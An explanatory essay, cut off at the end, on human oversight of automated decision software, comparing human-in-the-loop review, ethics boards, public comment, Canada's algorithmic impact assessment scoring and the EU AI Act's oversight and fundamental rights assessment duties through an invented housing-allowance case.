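# Human Oversight of AI Systems and Its Links to Ethics Boards, Public Comment, Impact Assessments and Law

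## Human checks on AI and the institutions that govern them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and have the power to correct or stop it. Organisations rely on it where software helps make important decisions about people, such as a diagnosis, a loan or a welfare payment. Societies also have institutions, most of them much older than AI, that decide whether an organisation may use such a system and on what terms. These include regulators, courts, ethics boards and procedures for public comment on proposed rules. Human oversight and these institutions are both called "accountability", so they are easy to confuse.

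In an invented case, a city pays a housing allowance to people who earn less than 1,500 a month. It uses software that reads each application and recommends payment or refusal, and a clerk looks at every recommendation before a letter goes out. One applicant earned 1,300 in each of two months and 2,200 in a third, when she took extra shifts because a colleague was ill. The software calculates a three-month average of 1,600 and recommends refusal. The clerk, who has forty files to finish by five o'clock, can click "accept" or "change".

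The company that made the software is its provider, and the city is the deployer because it uses the software. The applicant is one of the affected people because the system produces an output about her, though she never uses it and may not know it exists.

### Checks inside the system

The clerk is doing human-in-the-loop review, in which a person examines an AI system's output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises the consequential act. In machine learning, people's corrections help to train the model, which improves the product but does not specifically help the applicant.

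Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort these arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. They reserve "human in the loop" for a gate, where no output takes effect until the person approves it. With a switch, or "human on the loop", the output takes effect unless the person steps in. Both are review in the everyday sense, since the clerk can act before the letter leaves. But if the clerk is off sick, a gate holds up everyone's letters, while a switch lets refusals go out unread. Baum and Laux add that a compulsory signature is still a gate however routine it has become, so the presence of a gate does not show that the clerk looked at the letter. He also needs the information and the authority to act on what he sees. Some laws apply a similar test for meaningful human involvement, based on whether the person had the authority, information and time to change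 the decision.

Review is one of several technical accountability mechanisms, meaning features built into a system so that somebody can check or correct its conduct.

| Mechanism | In the benefits office | What it records | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step | No letter leaves until the clerk clicks | Who approved, and when | One letter |
| Override | The clerk departs from the recommendation and changes "refuse" to "pay" | The change, and the reason if the clerk has to type one | One wrong outcome |
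| Log | An automatic file of inputs, recommendations and clicks | What happened in each case | Nothing |
| Bias test | A comparison of refusals or errors between groups of applicants | A pattern across many cases | Nothing, until somebody acts on it |
| Stop control | A command that takes the software out of use | Who used it, and when | Every further recommendation |

A clerk who reviews files one at a time will not notice that shift workers lose the allowance more often than salaried workers. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person checks single outputs. In systemic oversight, developers or managers watch many outputs and redesign or retrain the system. In compliance oversight, officers enforce regulations and contracts. In the paper's hospital example, a radiologist can correct one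 AI-written report, while a governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor.

Logs have a different gap. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, distinguish records from a system, which describe how it ran, from records about it, which describe how people commissioned, built and tested it. The benefits office's log is the first kind, so it will hold the 1,600, the recommendation and the time the clerk clicked, but not the reason for choosing a three-month average. It also won't hold the clerk's reasoning unless the office makes him write it down. If the office requires a written reason for each override but not for each acceptance, agreeing becomes the quicker choice.

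Besides haste, human reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, refers to "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Even a diligent clerk can do this when the software has been right, or has seemed right, all day. Checking a file takes several minutes while agreeing takes a click, and a clerk who wrongly disagrees has his name on the mistake. Gaube and colleagues add that people are bad at long stretches of passive watching, and that productivity targets often reward fast acceptance. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. This danger is close to the centre of the scholar Ben Green's criticism of human oversight policies.

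### Institutions outside it

Suppose, though, that the clerk is alert and has enough time, and that the city council itself adopted the three-month average. Then the software has applied the rule correctly and the clerk who accepts the refusal has done his job, but the applicant is still refused. Her objection is to the rule itself, which is a matter for institutional governance, meaning the bodies and procedures outside the system that set its rules, judge it and impose consequences.

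An impact assessment is a structured written account of whom a system may harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it, usually completed before the system is used. In the benefits office, it would state that people with irregular hours may lose out, and that clerks will look at the latest month before refusing anyone. The people who write the assessment are often the ones who want the system. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes proposed laws that would have developers "self-study" the consequences of their own products. The document cannot stop a system by itself, so its effect depends on who reads it and whether that reader can refuse the system.

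An ethics board is a panel that reviews planned uses of AI on ethical grounds, with powers that range from advice to veto. The model comes from research on human subjects. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* (White, 2020) begins the modern part of its history with the trial of German doctors at Nuremberg, whose 1947 verdict listed ten conditions for permissible experiments. That code had no standing in American law, and review panels had a different origin. According to *¿Esperamos demasiado de los comités de ética en investigación existentes?* (Homedes and Ugalde, 2025), the US National Institutes of Health began requiring a panel's approval for clinical research in its own facilities in 1953, and the US Public Health Service widened the requirement in 1966.

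That same Public Health Service was then more than thirty years into a study at Tuskegee, Alabama. It followed 399 Black men with syphilis, without treating them or getting their informed consent, to learn how the disease progresses. Its planners had expected it to last six months. By 1945 doctors knew that penicillin worked, but officials decided that the data were too important to give up. White records that they made similar decisions in later years, the last after a review in 1969. Each review left the decision with the service that wanted the data. The journalist Jean Heller made the study public in July 1972, and two years later Congress passed the National Research Act. The CDC's *Effects on Research* gives 1974 as the date of the rule that an institutional review board must examine every study on people that the federal health department supports.

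Under the regulations published by the Department of Health and Human Services (2021), an institutional review board (IRB) has at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and if it refuses it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. The eCFR's *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research* also lets the board withdraw its approval later if researchers break its requirements or the study is linked to unexpected serious harm. Cal State East Bay's *Criteria for Approval or Suspension of Research* reproduces a further clause that gives the board a veto. The institution's officials may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not approved.

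Two things change when the research board model is applied to AI. First, research boards should leave aside the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, including effects on public policy. A board that kept to this limit could ask whether a trial of the housing software harmed the people in it, but not whether cities ought to use such software. Second, a company that sets up its own board decides how much authority to give it. Google launched an external advisory council on AI in 2019 and disbanded it days later. Drukarch and Viktorova, in *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*, attribute the council's end to public criticism of its membership and its lack of transparency, and argue that such bodies need binding authority over projects.

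Public comment is a formal period in which anyone may respond to a proposed rule before officials adopt it. Had the council published the three-month average as a proposal, a shift worker or a union could have pointed out the problem with overtime when it was easiest to fix. Commenters have no veto, so the council could have read every letter and still adopted the average. Their leverage is mostly procedural. Where a statute requires a comment period, a court can strike down a rule adopted without one.

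A regulator is a public authority that enforces a body of law across many organisations. Depending on its statute, it can demand records, inspect, fine or forbid a use, and it does not have to wait for a complaint. A court generally cannot act until someone brings a case. It can then overturn the decision to refuse an applicant, award compensation or find the whole practice unlawful. But the applicant has to know that there is something to contest, and she cannot learn from a letter that reads "your income exceeds the limit" that the income figure was an average or that software was involved.

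### Accountability as a relation

These checks and institutions have different functions, and a definition by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens helps to tell them apart. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can include fines, a forced resignation, a veto or damaging publicity, and they can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to act.

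Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Some would consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never imposed, distinguishes accountability from merely providing information. However, he prefers the milder word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who often cannot punish but still get results. Kun (2025) applies the idea to AI more bluntly in *Can AI be Accountable?*: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability."

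Under this definition, a log is not a forum, because it can supply information but cannot question or judge anyone. Publishing the log would not change that, since, as Bovens notes, transparency does not guarantee scrutiny by any particular body. The software is not the actor either. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that algorithms are neither moral nor legal agents, while the organisations that design and deploy them can answer for them. In the benefits office, those organisations are the provider and the city.

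The clerk is a harder case, because he does judge something and his judgement has an effect. However, he judges only an output. Neither the city nor the provider owes him an explanation of the average, and he can impose nothing on either. He is on the actor's side, as one of several people whose work produced the refusal. An engineer wrote the formula, a purchasing officer bought it, the council picked three months and the clerk clicked. Bovens calls the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases the problem of many hands. A court can get round it by holding the city responsible as a single body. Without such a forum, the clerk can easily get the blame, because his name is in the log.

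Public comment also falls outside the definition, because Bovens classes consultation as input to a policy, with no justification, judgement or consequences. A research review board comes much closer, because the researcher must submit a plan and answer for it, and the board can refuse. The fit is imperfect, since Bovens thinks of accountability as concerning past conduct and a board mostly reviews future work, but he counts a forum's veto among the possible consequences. *A relationship and not a thing* adds the public as a third party, with courts often settling disputes over harms. This matters to the applicant because, if there were only two parties, the city and its regulator could settle everything without her.

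Forums are slow, though, and her rent is due on Friday. The clerk is probably the only person who can get her the money by then. But his override will not help the next shift worker, whose file may go to a different clerk.

### Four questions for comparing cases

Arrangements like this one vary a good deal between a welfare office, a police department and a software company. Four questions bring out where they differ:

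- Who set the standard that the reviewer applies?
- What record reaches the institution?
- Who can stop the system?
- What say do affected people have?

The council might have set the three-month average in an open vote, or an engineer who needed a default value might have chosen it. The clerk's screen looks the same either way, so watching him work reveals little about where the standard came from. If the engineer chose it, no public body may ever have considered it.

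Chappidi and colleagues ask that records be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the forum that receives them. A judge given a year of raw click data may still have no account of how decisions were made. A simple figure can also mislead. If clerks changed none of ten thousand recommendations, the software may be excellent, or the clerks may not be reading the recommendations.

The clerk can stop a letter, but the power to stop the software may lie with his manager, the council, the provider or a regulator. The formal right to stop it is not enough. A manager who has already laid off half the clerks, for example, will find it hard to switch the software off. Gaube and colleagues count willingness among the things an overseer needs, and cost among the factors that make an intervention feasible or not.

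Affected people may have no say at all, or they may have a right to learn that software played a part, a way to appeal, a chance to comment on the rule, or a seat on the board that reviews it. The applicant could help to change the average for everyone before the council adopts it, but after she is refused, she can usually contest only her own refusal. The research rules that shaped ethics boards also protect people through informed consent, which lets them decline to take part. But someone who needs the allowance to pay her rent cannot realistically decline to be assessed by the software.

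## Canada's impact assessment and the human decision it can require

Nothing in the housing example required the city to employ a clerk. In Canada, however, the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department to complete an impact assessment before it uses software to help decide people's cases, and the score determines whether a human must make the final decision.

The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that manages the federal administration, issues the directive, and its Secretariat maintains it. According to the Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*, officials began drafting the directive in October 2017 and launched it in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The Secretariat amended it in 2021, in 2023 and on 24 June 2025. Before the 2023 amendment, it consulted more than 30 groups, including universities, unions, civil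 society organisations and the Canadian Human Rights Commission. The Secretariat lists workshops and roundtables for the directive, whereas it held an open public consultation on its AI strategy in 2024.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in 2023, covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in decisions that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department therefore cannot avoid the assessment by having an officer sign every decision letter. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* likewise includes systems that only support a decision. But the directive binds only federal institutions, so it would not apply to a city's housing office, and it did not apply to the Edmonton police trial of cameras with face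 recognition.

### The questionnaire and the four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or what the department does to reduce the risk. The department's own staff fill in the questionnaire once when they start designing a system and again before they put it into use. They must publish the final result on the government's open data portal.

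| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

Many of the questions have a fixed set of answers. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), officials choose whether the effects of a decision are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible. They also rate the decision's effect on people's rights from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and must describe how they arrived at the rating. The department then divides its risk points by 169. A result of up to 25% puts the system at level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50%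 at level II (moderate), 51% to 75% at level III (high), and anything above that at level IV (very high).

Data carries slightly more points than impact, so a system that draws sensitive data from many sources can outscore one that does more harm. A system that scored all 52 impact points, all 8 decision points and nothing elsewhere would have 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is level II, and would need another 27 points to reach level III. A real system with such grave effects would probably score many of those points, if only because it would use personal information, but a simple tool that a department built itself on tidy data might not.

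Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is strict on mitigation questions, since a department gets no points for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but on risk questions it can make a system look safer than it is. Peer reviewers could catch some of these errors, and the Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* prompts them to look for answers that point to a different impact level. However, the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires peer review only at levels II, III and IV, so a system wrongly placed at level I can go without the review that might have caught the error.

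### The duties at each level

The table lists the main duties as proposed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft that preceded the June 2025 amendment.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | Plain-language notice that software plays a part | As level I | Notice also leads to the published explanation | As level III |
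| Explanation | General account of the system on a public website | Also individual reasons for anyone refused a benefit or service | As level II | As level II |
| Training | Basic, by role | Basic, by role | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Human decision | Not compulsory, but staff check quality and can override | As level I | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
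| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is the senior civil servant in charge of a programme, and the deputy head is the top civil servant in the department. The experts who review the system can come from other government bodies, universities, non-governmental organisations or a specialist contractor. The department must publish their review, or a plain summary of it, before the system is used. From level II upwards, the department must also analyse how automation could affect different groups, for example by gender, age, race or disability.

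The explanation duty would help the shift worker in the housing example. The only explanation in her letter was that her income exceeded the limit. Under the draft, a department that refuses someone a benefit at level II or above has to describe the main factors behind the software's output and how officers used it. That description should reveal the three-month average, which she has reason to dispute.

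At levels III and IV the human decision is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. The 2023 text already required this, along with "specific human intervention points" earlier in the process. The draft added that people review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness and can override them. Under the usual test for meaningful human involvement, this gives the officer authority, and the training gives some of the information. Neither text sets a minimum time per file, so a department could comply while giving officers too little time to review each file properly.

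The Secretariat describes the June 2025 amendment as improving transparency, the accountability of senior officials, and testing and monitoring. The draft added notice and staff training for level I systems and senior approval for systems below level III, none of which the 2023 text required. It extended peer review to the assessment itself and removed an option that let departments publish a system's specifications in a journal instead of consulting an expert. It also required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and to use these records to find and correct faults. Under this last change, if the clerk changes "refuse" to "pay" for one shift worker after another, somebody above him is supposed to see the pattern.

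The draft also omits two clauses of the 2023 text. One required departments to release custom source code that the government owns, with exceptions for classified data, and the other stated that non-compliance could bring any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. The draft does, however, have the government's Chief Information Officer monitor departments and recommend improvements. Before launching a system, each department would also have to send the Secretariat a summary of how the system is fair and effective and meets the directive's requirements.

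### How a system can lose its human decision

Suppose a federal department ran the housing software and its answers came to 88 of 169 risk points. That is 52%, which puts the system at level III, so a human must make the final decision.

The tool then takes 15% off a department's risk score if the department has earned at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points. For the housing software, this cuts 13.2 points and leaves 74.8, or 44% of 169, which puts the system at level II. At that level, the clerk no longer has to make the decision, the deputy head no longer has to approve the software, and the staff need only basic training. The applicant would still get an explanation and one expert would still review the system, but the department could refuse her application without anybody having read her file.

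Any raw score from 87 to 99 also drops from level III to level II. A raw score from 129 to 149 drops from level IV to level III, so the system no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval or a second reviewer. A raw score from 44 to 49 drops from level II to level I, where no expert has to review the system.

Consultation barely enters into this. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so a department needs 62 points. Consultation is worth 10 and the other mitigation questions are worth 67, so a department can skip the consultation questions entirely and still earn the cut, with five points to spare. It would have to do nearly everything else, since 62 out of 67 is 93%, so this isn't a cheap way out. But it can be done without speaking to a single shift worker. Even a department that does consult outsiders may not speak to one, because "clients or their representatives" is one of eleven options on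 the list of outside groups, next to industry, academia and international organisations. (The directive separately makes departments consult their own lawyers, whatever the score.)

The other 67 points are for good data, privacy protection and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails, system-generated reasons and a process for challenging decisions. Several of these are technical accountability mechanisms, and under this scoring a department can substitute them for the human decision.

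The discount gives officials a reason to build an appeal process and test their data before launch, when changes are easier to make. A department that does this may well protect applicants better than one that has a tired clerk check the output of a bad system. But the levels are supposed to describe how serious a decision's effects are. The Government of Canada's draft defines level III by effects that are high, difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing. Better data makes a wrongful refusal less likely, but it does not make an eviction any easier to undo. It would make more sense to let the discount reduce the paperwork and to use the raw score to determine whether a human must decide.

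Some systems get no score reduction. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance system list both the raw and current scores as 30, on an older version of the questionnaire. The software identifies claims that a recalculation would not change, so that officers can leave them alone. It was rated level I, with no peer review, no notice and no group analysis. Officers do recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, but a client who gets no notice has little reason to ask.

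### The case for the directive

Anyone can do this calculation because the Secretariat publishes the questions, weights and thresholds. Departments must also publish their results, so a researcher, lawyer or applicant can find out what officials believed about a system before they launched it. Like the EU's later rights assessment, the directive requires the organisation using the system to record this, and that organisation knows more than the vendor about the people the system will affect.

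The greatest strength of Canada's rule is probably its breadth. It applies even when an officer signs the decision, so it covers departments whose officers routinely agree with the software. Its requirements depend on the effect on the applicant and become stricter as that effect becomes more serious. Departments may have to submit a tool that could do irreversible harm to people to cabinet ministers, but not one that sorts mail.

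The main weakness of Canada's process as institutional governance is that the government runs every stage. The department answers the questions, picks the reviewers and, up to level III, approves its own system. In Bovens's terms, the department is the actor and the Treasury Board is the forum, and both answer to the same cabinet. At level IV the Treasury Board can refuse a system before launch, but the directive gives no such power to an outside regulator or to the people whose cases the system handles. Those people get notice, an explanation and information about any existing appeals.

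### Visa triage

Outside researchers have examined one assessment closely. The federal department Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared the department's published assessment and the accompanying peer review with what applicants wrote about the visa process on Reddit.

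The assessment put the system at level II, so the directive did not require a human to make the final decision, but the department kept one anyway. The software sorts applications by complexity and can find an applicant eligible, but it cannot refuse anybody. An officer checks every applicant for admissibility and makes the final decision. Officers do not see the sorting rules or the software's analysis of the file. This is a sensible defence against automation bias, because they cannot defer to a recommendation they never see. It also makes it hard for them to notice when the sorting goes wrong.

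The document is less informative about the software itself. Only nine of its 65 risk questions call for a long written answer. The department reports that it tests for bias, keeps audit trails and logs overrides, but many of the supporting documents are not public. The document gives little detail on which facts about an applicant the software uses or how it defines complexity. The department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that the tool only sorts applications and makes only favourable findings.

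The National Research Council, a federal research agency, did the peer review. Its reviewers found that the software is a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, and praised its transparency. They called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear" and endorsed retraining the model every three months. They suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks, but the department declined because these are harder to explain. The review mostly covers the modelling method, including how the developers dealt with having relatively few refusals to learn from, and has much less on how officers reach their decisions. An expert can review the method well without considering whether the sorting is fair to people from a particular country, which would be an applicant's first question.

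In September 2025, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration to study the applicants' side. The earliest post was from June 2021. Software grouped the posts by topic into 42 clusters, which the researchers then read and merged by hand. Three clusters, containing about 5% of the posts (roughly 160), dealt specifically with visitor visas. One covered refusals and how to strengthen an application, another waiting times, and the third when and how to apply. The researchers coded these posts closely and found three asymmetries between the official account and the applicants' experience.

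They call one epistemic, meaning it concerns who knows what. The department and its reviewers can inspect the decision tree, while applicants try to work out the criteria from each other's refusals. One poster described a friend who applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay. An officer refused the visa, partly because of insufficient funds, and the poster asked whether that amount was really not enough.

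The difference between jurisdictions comes from where people apply. The official documents describe one set of rules that applies equally to everyone, but applicants speculate about whether their passport, their visa office or an existing US visa makes a difference. The assessment covers bias testing for gender but contains little about nationality or wealth.

The researchers' category of temporal-relational asymmetry covers waiting and its effects on families and jobs. Posters compared their own dates with official processing times of more than a year. One woman was trying to get her parents a visa before her baby was due, after the department had already refused them once.

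These posts can't show what the software did to anyone. Officers made the refusal decisions, and a layover refusal would be just as baffling if the department had no software. Reddit users are also not a representative sample of visa applicants, and the researchers do not treat them as one. The study is therefore better evidence about refusal letters than about the algorithm. Its point about waiting is stronger, because sorting does affect who waits. The software speeds up simple applications but does little for those it marks as complex, so a system that never refuses anyone can still leave some people worse off than others. The questionnaire is poorly suited to detecting this. In the 2025 wording, officials rate how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible, but no question in the impact section covers how long people wait for the decision.

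### How many systems have an assessment

Outsiders could examine the visa system because its department had published an assessment. In November 2025 the government released its first register of federal AI systems, which makes it easier to see how common published assessments are. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries for *Bureaucratic Silences*. The entries came from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. About 86% of the systems are meant for government employees, 44% are still in development and 39% are in operation. Microsoft supplied 46 of the systems.

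The researchers found few completed impact assessments among the entries. They also cite a count by the Starling Centre at Western University, in which 4% of 303 automated government tools had a public assessment. This isn't a compliance rate, because the directive covers only systems in operation that help to decide people's cases. A department can use a translation tool or a chatbot for its own staff without assessing it. Measuring compliance would require knowing how many of the 303 tools the directive covers.

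The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool ranks possible matches to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing on how officers review its flags. Entries typically describe what the tools can do and how much time they should save, and rarely cover staff training or how an employee should treat a doubtful output. Das and colleagues conclude that a register like this offers "visibility without contestability". Their evidence is the text of the entries, so it does not show whether border officers have good instructions.

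The immigration department's Chinook tool does not appear in the register under that name. Officers have used Chinook since 2018 to condense visa files into short summaries, which lets them decide much faster. Immigration lawyers complained that it led to generic refusals that ignored the evidence applicants had sent. The department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI, and makes no decisions.

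None of those points determines whether the directive applies. Its definition covers "any technology" that assists an officer's judgement, and summarizing a file for the officer who will decide on it looks a lot like assistance. The Secretariat oversees compliance, but each department makes the initial decision on whether its own tool falls under the directive. If officials decide that it doesn't, they don't fill in the questionnaire and the tool never gets an impact level.

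## Human oversight and rights assessment under the EU AI Act

A Canadian department assesses its own system and, below level IV, also approves it. The European Union's AI Act requires the organisation that writes the assessment to send it to an outside authority. The Act also binds companies, including the provider, which must make human review possible before any city buys the software.

Most of these duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Some of these systems are components of regulated products such as medical devices and toys. Others are stand-alone systems for uses listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and decisions on public benefits.

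The housing software may not count as AI under the Act. The amended text, reproduced with the changes marked in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A program that averages three months of income under a rule set by the council probably doesn't infer anything, though Canada's directive would still cover it. If the city had instead bought a model trained on thousands of old files, which estimates whether an applicant will stay under the income limit and recommends payment or refusal, the Act would treat it as high-risk.

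### From the provider's design to the clerk's desk

Article 14 obliges the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The overseer must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
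- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to police, border and asylum authorities, the most likely users of such systems, where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

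The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks, the oversight measures and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. Article 26 requires the city to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months. If the city has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

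Neither article defines effective oversight. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, found that the Commission's draft called for competent overseers but gave little guidance on how to make their work effective. The final text is hardly more specific. It sets no minimum time per file and no share of errors that the clerk must catch. A deadline of forty files by five o'clock may breach the duty to give him the "necessary support", but the city won't know for certain until a regulator or a court decides.

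Article 14 also mentions only one kind of reviewer error, automation bias. It does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Laux records that in 2023 the European Parliament proposed a clause against human interference that would increase risks or worsen the system's performance. The final article does not include this clause.

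### Who has to assess the effect on people's rights

Articles 14 and 26 cover high-risk systems generally, but Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from only some deployers.

| Deployer and use | Must it assess the effect on rights? |
|---|---|
| City deciding who gets a benefit | Yes, as a public body |
| Private firm providing a public service with a listed system | Yes |
| Bank scoring people's creditworthiness | Yes |
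| Insurer assessing risk or setting prices for life or health cover | Yes |
| Private employer sorting job applicants | No |
| Operator of a safety system for critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | No |

A private employer can therefore use a high-risk system to help reject thousands of applicants without assessing the effect on their rights. It must tell the applicants that they are subject to the system and inform workers' representatives before using such a system in the workplace. Data protection law may separately require the employer to assess how it handles personal data.

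A deployer required to carry out a rights assessment must describe how, how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they may suffer. It must also describe its human oversight measures and what it will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain.

The city only has to describe how it will implement the oversight measures in the provider's instructions. It could write that a trained clerk reviews every recommendation, without any evidence that clerks catch mistakes. Article 27 also does not require the city to justify using the software. The assessment covers the first use. In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider, so many cities could share the vendor's account of the risks. A city must update the information if it finds that something has changed.

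Current practice suggests that these documents could be narrow. FRA (2025), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, warns that AI can profoundly affect people's rights where it helps to decide who receives benefits or asylum. Riehle (2026) reports in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* that the agency interviewed developers, vendors and users of AI in these fields and in education, employment and policing. PONT Data & Privacy (2025) reports that the organisations' risk assessments often dealt only with privacy and non-discrimination, and rarely took systematic account of the rights that matter most to the shift worker, which are the rights to good administration and to an effective remedy.

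Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not require a city to consult the people affected by a high-risk AI system when it assesses the system's impact on their rights. A non-binding recital suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. Canada's impact assessment gives departments points for consulting people. Under the EU Act, the city must tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system. An applicant who is refused can ask the city to explain the system's role in the decision and can complain to the market surveillance authority, but these protections apply only after the city has chosen the software.

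When the assessment is finished, the city notifies the authority of the results and can then start using the system. The city may be exempt from sending the notice if the authority has allowed emergency use of the system, for example on grounds of public security. Article 27 sets no waiting period and gives the authority no power to approve or reject the assessment. If a notice alarms the authority, it has to use its general powers to demand documents, investigate a system that seems to endanger people's rights, and order the operator to correct or withdraw it.

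The Act's penalties are also weaker for rights assessments than for human oversight. As adopted in 2024, it sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching certain provisions, including Article 26 (which covers oversight by deployers) but not Article 27 (which requires the rights assessment). Penalties for a missing rights assessment therefore depend on national law.

This is still better than Canada's approach in one respect, because the authority is outside the organisation that wants the system. It can question the city, although the Act doesn't require it to. However, the public sees less than in Canada. A Canadian department publishes its completed result, while under the 2024 text a European public body enters a summary of its findings in an EU database, and banks and insurers don't have to enter one.

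### The delay, the standards and the template

The duties on stand-alone high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cooley, and the duties for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the requirements will apply to systems already on the market before December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies them after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified. Cooley lists 2030 as the deadline for all public-authority systems, but the Act as adopted in 2024 set that date in its rule on older systems. On Orrick's reading, a city that installs its housing model in November 2027 could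 run it for more than two and a half years before having to comply, while a city that installs a new one a month later would have to comply at once.

According to the regulation's preamble, the delay happened because national governments were late in setting up the authorities and procedures, and the technical standards were also late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards that included human oversight, but those standards were still not available when the EU amended the Act. The amendment also has the Commission request unified standards, so that a manufacturer can follow one set for both the AI Act and the older product laws.

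The law presumes that a provider that follows these standards complies with the Act, so technical committees rather than legislators will decide much of what "effectively overseen" means. Laux reviewed the international AI standards published by August 2023 and found general statements about the importance of human decision-makers, but no further detail on how to make oversight effective.

Deployers are also waiting for the questionnaire that Article 27 instructs the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to develop for the rights assessment. Regulia's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)*, a compliance vendor's guide from before the postponement, reported that the Office had not published one. The amended article still requires the Office to develop it, and adds that deployers must be able to refer to their data protection assessment, or paste in parts of it, where relevant.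 This will save them work, but may also encourage them to focus on privacy, which they already cover. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes an alternative guide that two non-governmental bodies wrote to make the assessment more than a compliance exercise.

### What 1,411 professionals did with AI advice

In 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how they first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The researchers measured how well the applicants would work by having them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. Each applicant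 also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. On average, applicants solved 61 sums and repaid 108 units.

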